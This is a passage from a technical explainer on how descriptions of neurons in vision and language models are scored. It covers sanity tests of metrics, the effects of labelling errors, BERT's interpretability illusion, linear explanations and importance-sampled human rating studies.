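A good metric must pass both tests, but passing them is not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, yet unlike correlation, it changes when every activation rises by the same amount. For the six photographs of the "pets" neuron, with activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), cosine similarity gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.71. If we add 1 to every activation, the wrong description scores higher, with 0.95 for "animal" and 0.89 for "pet".

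On the concept neurons of a bird model, the same change lowered the metric's result in the known-concept test from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' results did not change. (The paper's text gives a drop from 0.99 to 0.01, but 0.90 agrees with its main results.) The next layer can cancel a constant shift in a hidden neuron's activation, so the shift should not affect the neuron's description. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead.

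Another example is the harmonic mean of recall and the AUC that ranks inputs by activation. It passed both tests on ideal units, but in the known-concept test with broader categories, it scored 0.889 with the dataset's labels and only 0.008 with SigLIP's. The harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy scored 0.889 and 0.704, and the second score is about the same as correlation's with SigLIP's labels.

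### Real categories instead of random labels

In practice, a description that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all dogs instead of spaniels, rather than random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. For the 1,000 class neurons, they replaced each class with the smallest category that contains it. For the 400 broader-category units, they kept only each category's largest subcategory.

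The five passing metrics passed again, although F1 and IoU only just passed the missing-labels version, with 92 per cent each. Most verdicts were the same as with random labels but the percentages differed, although Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical. In the extra-labels version, balanced accuracy fell on 65 per cent of neurons, compared with none when the labels were random.

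The size of the categories probably explains the difference. An ImageNet class has 50 validation photographs. Doubling the labels adds 50 more, which lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, too little to count. A category of four classes adds 150 and lowers it by about 0.0015. The WordNet check supports the tests as a model of real mistakes, but also shows that the failure rates depend on how overly broad the description is.

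Both the random and the WordNet versions of the extra-labels test start from a description that fits reasonably well. If the description is poor, random extra labels can raise its IoU, just as a weakly related OR term can for Mu and Andreas's compositional formulas. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, the IoU rises on average if, for example, it starts at 0.02 and the unit is active on 5 per cent of the inputs outside its description. A metric that passed the test can therefore still give broader descriptions higher scores when no good description is available.

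### Wrong labels, missing labels and shared descriptions

The tests also assume that the original labels are right. If raters mislabel 1 per cent of the inputs in the earlier example, in either direction, about 1,000 silent inputs appear to fit the correct description, ten times as many as really do. The description's correlation drops from 1 to 0.30 and its F1 to 0.17, while its balanced accuracy is still 0.99. Correlation and F1 pass the extra-labels test because a few wrong positives lower them sharply, but this also makes them vulnerable to labelling errors.

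Generated test inputs have the opposite problem. Their labels are incomplete because researchers count ordinary control photographs as not fitting the description, even when some do. A metric sensitive to missing labels would therefore lower the score of a correct description. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that metrics such as CoSy's AUC suit this source of labels, but say researchers should not rely on them alone. They suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did, or having a model label every input. *Semantic Regexes* likewise pairs scores that resemble precision and recall.

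*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features can share one description. In one published set of annotations, 101 features have the description "plural nouns". The paper proposes checking whether a description distinguishes its feature from the features with the most similar activity. An alternative that takes less compute is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the description.

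The two sanity tests cover part of this problem. If each of the 101 features responds to different plural nouns, the description is too broad for each, which should lower its F1 or IoU. If they all respond to the same words, the description is correct for each feature, so dividing its score by 101 makes little sense as a measure of accuracy.

### The cost of measuring rare units

Unlike recall, the metrics that pass both tests also require labels for inputs that don't activate the neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling all of ImageNet's validation images for one neuron and one description costs about $600 with three raters. A small random sample is cheaper, but if the neuron rarely activates, the sample may contain no inputs that activate it.

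Yan and colleagues derived limits on how far a score from a random sample is likely to be from its true value. For accuracy on 100,000 inputs, their formula gives a margin of 0.004 at 95 per cent confidence. For the IoU of the too-broad description in the earlier example, the margin is about 0.10, because IoU uses only the 200 inputs that activate the neuron or fit the description.

Accuracy also settled fastest in their simulations, but this is a poor reason to prefer it, because the too-broad description lowers accuracy by only 0.001, less than the margin of error. The same description lowers IoU by 0.5, five times the margin.

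Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can oversample strongly active inputs without failing the extra-labels test if they weight each sampled input by the number of inputs it represents. With top-and-random sampling, each of the 25 random inputs in the example would represent about 4,000. This weighting removes the bias but leaves a very noisy estimate, because a single extra input in the sample would count as about 4,000 errors, and 97.5 per cent of samples would contain none. A reliable estimate also needs more of the silent inputs that are likely to fit the description, which random sampling seldom finds.

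## Human raters and the limits of judging only the strongest activations

People could supply the labels that correlation, F1 and IoU require, but most rating studies only show them the images that activate a unit most, along with one or more descriptions, and ask how well each description fits. Network Dissection's check on Mechanical Turk used 15 images per unit. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the studies for CLIP-Dissect and for Describe-and-Dissect, a later method that writes descriptions with a language model, followed the same design.

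A study that shows raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly measures only recall, because every image shown activates the unit. Generalising from it requires assuming that the strongest activations are typical of the rest.

### One BERT neuron, several apparent meanings

A neuron's strongest activations may not have the same meaning in two datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through the language model BERT, picked a neuron in the final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to follow a clear pattern, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset followed a different one. The researchers call this an "interpretability illusion" and give evidence that it is general and reproducible in BERT.

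They trace the illusion to the narrow range of English sentences in common text collections and to the geometry of BERT's embedding space, the vector space in which it represents text. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, and its top sentences lie furthest along that direction. The direction may match a concept throughout the space, only in one region, or only among the sentences of one dataset.

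Suppose a neuron's activation rises with either old-fashioned wording or numbers. In a collection of Victorian novels, the sentences that activate it most would be archaic dialogue, and in a collection of sports reports they would be match results. Raters who saw either set would agree on a description and give it high marks. Showing them weaker activations from the same collection might not help, because the whole collection could show the same misleading pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use several datasets.

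### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Even within one dataset, the top images may say little about what a neuron does for the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 paper by Oikarinen and Weng, measured this in ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded two changes for each ImageNet validation image, in accuracy and in loss (the error that training minimises), each as a share of the network's total. The neuron's impact on an image, I(x), is the average of the two, with signs chosen so that a positive value means the neuron helps. The share of its total impact that comes from the fraction β of images with the highest activations is then

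TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives averages over neurons.

| Images included | β | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 15 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| top 100 | 0.2% | 0.45% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| top 1,000 | 2% | 3.5% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| top 5,000 | 10% | 14.8% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
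| top 25,000 | 50% | 59.5% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN describes a neuron from 15 images, which account for about 0.3 per cent of the neuron's effect, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100, which account for about 1.5 per cent.

Oikarinen and Weng call the impact "distributed quite evenly", but their figures for the last layers show a less even spread. The top 100 images have 7.6 times the impact of average ones, and in layer 4 a tenth of the images accounts for almost two fifths of the total. Because the formula adds up absolute changes, it counts tiny, random shifts in loss on thousands of images, which may inflate the share attributed to weak activations. Still, the top 15 or 100 images are far too few to explain most of what a neuron does.

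A neuron can also respond to different content at lower activations. Neuron 136 in layer 4 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. The descriptions produced by the older methods mention only the snow. Raters who saw only the top images would accept them because they would never see the dog-like animals. Another neuron responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different activation levels.

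### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose to describe such neurons with several weighted concepts, which they call a linear explanation. It predicts the activation on image x as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …,

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present. With the description "3 × dog + 2 × cat", a photograph with a 0.9 probability of a dog and 0.1 of a cat gets a predicted activation of 2.9.

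The probabilities come from dataset labels or SigLIP. A sparse regression finds promising concepts. A search then adds one concept at a time, trying the ten with the highest weights and keeping whichever predicts the neuron best. It stops at ten concepts or when another would improve the prediction too little. Because the regression uses images from the whole activation range, weak activations also influence the result.

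Oikarinen and Weng score a description by correlating s(x) with the real activations on 10,000 held-out images. The probabilities come from a larger SigLIP model than the one used to find the descriptions. For ResNet-50's layer 4, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for linear descriptions based on SigLIP. Ablation scores were much lower, at 0.07 for the linear descriptions and at most about 0.02 for the others.

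Most of this lead comes from using more than one concept per description. When *Beyond Top Activations* limited linear descriptions to a single concept, they scored 0.24, so choosing a better single concept accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.19 lead over CLIP-Dissect. The model that chose the descriptions was also related to the one that scored them. The lead persisted with a simulator from a different family, though a model was still doing the scoring.

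### Estimating correlation from a few hundred images

*Beyond Top Activations*, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses human judges to estimate the correlation over all inputs. A worker sees a description and 15 images and ticks the ones that contain the concept. The researchers already know the neuron's activations on every image, so they need workers only to supply the concept vector.

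Labelling every image for every description would cost too much, so the study labels a sample. A correlation is an average. If ãᵢ and c̃ᵢ are the activation and the concept entry for image i, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then r = (1/n) Σ ãᵢc̃ᵢ. Images that both activate the neuron and fit the description contribute most. Importance sampling draws them more often and gives each one less weight. If image i has probability qᵢ of being drawn, then for a sample of m images

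r ≈ (1/m) Σ ãᵢc̃ᵢ / (n qᵢ).

The estimate varies least when qᵢ is proportional to |ãᵢc̃ᵢ|. Because c̃ᵢ is unknown before the rating, the study uses SigLIP's prediction instead. It also mixes in 20 per cent uniform sampling so that every image can be drawn.

A simplified, invented example shows the gain. A neuron is active on 200 of 10,000 photographs, and its description fits 100 photographs, including 80 of those 200. We want to estimate the share of photographs that both activate the neuron and fit its description, which is 0.008. We draw 80 per cent of our sample from the 200 photographs that activate the neuron and 20 per cent from all 10,000.

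| Photographs | Number | Probability of each, per draw | Weight, 1 / (n qᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 200 | 0.00402 | 0.025 |
| Neuron silent | 9,800 | 0.00002 | 5 |

Twenty draws contain about 16 active photographs, of which perhaps six fit the description. The estimate is then 6 × 0.025 / 20, or 0.0075. Twenty uniform draws have an 85 per cent chance of including none of the 80 photographs, which would give an estimate of 0. Including one would give an estimate of 0.05. Uniform sampling would need nearly 1,200 photographs to be as precise.

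The gain from this sampling method depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, when SigLIP identified the concept almost perfectly, the method's average error was 9 per cent of the true correlation, compared with 68 per cent for uniform sampling. When SigLIP did little better than chance, both methods had an average error of about 27 per cent. The method therefore helps least with concepts that SigLIP recognises poorly, which are the ones that most need a human judge.

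### Combining unreliable ratings

In the invented example, one mistaken tick on a silent photograph would add 5/20, or 25 percentage points, to the estimated share of photographs that fit the description, when the true share is 1 per cent. Mistakes are common. Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 23 per cent of the time on images with known ImageNet labels.

The study therefore treats each concept entry as the probability that the concept is present given the ratings. With an error rate η,

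odds after rating = odds before rating × ((1 − η) / η)^(yes votes − no votes).

The starting probability is either 0.05 for every image or SigLIP's own estimate. With η = 0.23, three raters produce these entries:

| Yes votes | Plain average | Majority vote | Starting from 0.05 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
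| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 |

Two votes out of three are weak evidence for a rare concept if SigLIP's output is ignored, because mistaken votes then outnumber correct ones. The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate on every image. A version that let the error rate vary between images did slightly worse.

*Beyond Top Activations* estimates that importance sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold and the Bayesian step cuts the number of ratings about 3-fold, for a combined reduction of about 40-fold. The 2025 preprint by Oikarinen and colleagues had claimed 150-fold, based on a test with five neurons and a 13 per cent error rate. The final version used ten neurons, so the reduction seems to depend heavily on the test.

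The main study used 180 images per description and three raters per image, at 0.4 cents per rating, or $2.16 for each pair of neuron and description. The expected error is about 25 per cent of the true correlation when using the fixed starting probability and 20 per cent when using SigLIP's. For a true correlation of 0.20, the average errors are about 0.05 and 0.04 respectively. Errors are probably larger for real descriptions, because the test used neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

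### Which descriptions came out best

The main study used five methods to describe 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet networks, giving 1,000 neuron-description pairs. One method, MAIA, is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses. The linear descriptions were limited to one concept each. The table gives the average correlations for each starting probability.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
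|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one concept | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear descriptions rank first in every column. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this is because they are the only ones tested that aim to cover the whole activation range. However, SigLIP also selected these descriptions, so using its estimates in the ratings may favour them. With the fixed starting probability, their lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 shrinks from 0.088 to 0.009. That lead is not statistically significant on either network, although the leads over the other three methods are.

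The two methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones, and MAIA cost between $65 and $116 per 100 neurons. The study attributes this performance to the uneven quality of their descriptions and to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes the descriptions too specific. MAIA gave the best description for some neurons, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but sometimes returned only "Undetermined Selectivity".

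All the averages are low. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, which a single concept can't cover. A few neurons in ViT-B/16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

In a separate check, the researchers used the descriptions to find ResNet-50 neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. Linear descriptions again did best, but on scenes they only narrowly beat CLIP-Dissect, with an average AUC of 0.727 compared with 0.726. Describe-and-Dissect beat INVERT there, so the check supports the ranking only loosely.

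### What raters can settle, and where they fail

Human ratings can show whether people interpret a description the same way the scoring model does. The scoring model and the model that wrote the description may both misinterpret the same wording, especially if they belong to the same family. People can expose these shared errors by labeling images from the wording alone.

For familiar concepts, a model may still be a better use of a small budget than human raters. On the ten test neurons, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. Combining the two worked best between about 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best above that. But the correct descriptions of these neurons were ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognises well, so the comparison is weak evidence about unfamiliar concepts.

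Raters' agreement also fell on real descriptions. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 for workers on the test neurons but only 0.27 and 0.19 in the main study. All the workers had at least a 98 per cent approval rate on more than 10,000 earlier tasks. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on samples from the test neurons, so more careful raters would help. Some of the disagreement comes from the descriptions, since nobody can reliably tick the photographs that show "Undetermined Selectivity" or an abstract label such as CLIP-Dissect's "fostering".

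Specialist concepts require different raters. Crowdworkers may not know that "leporid" covers rabbits, and they can't judge a description of a medical finding. Their ratings may therefore be biased towards simple descriptions over more exact ones. Experts can rate the descriptions instead, as in the study of medical search features, but each rating costs much more.

Low-level patterns pose a different problem because the workers say only whether a concept is present anywhere in an image, and most photographs contain some green or some vertical edges. A neuron in an early layer may respond to such a pattern in one small region, which a yes-or-no answer for the whole image can't capture. The CVPR study tested only late layers, where this matters less, so its ranking of methods may not hold for earlier layers.
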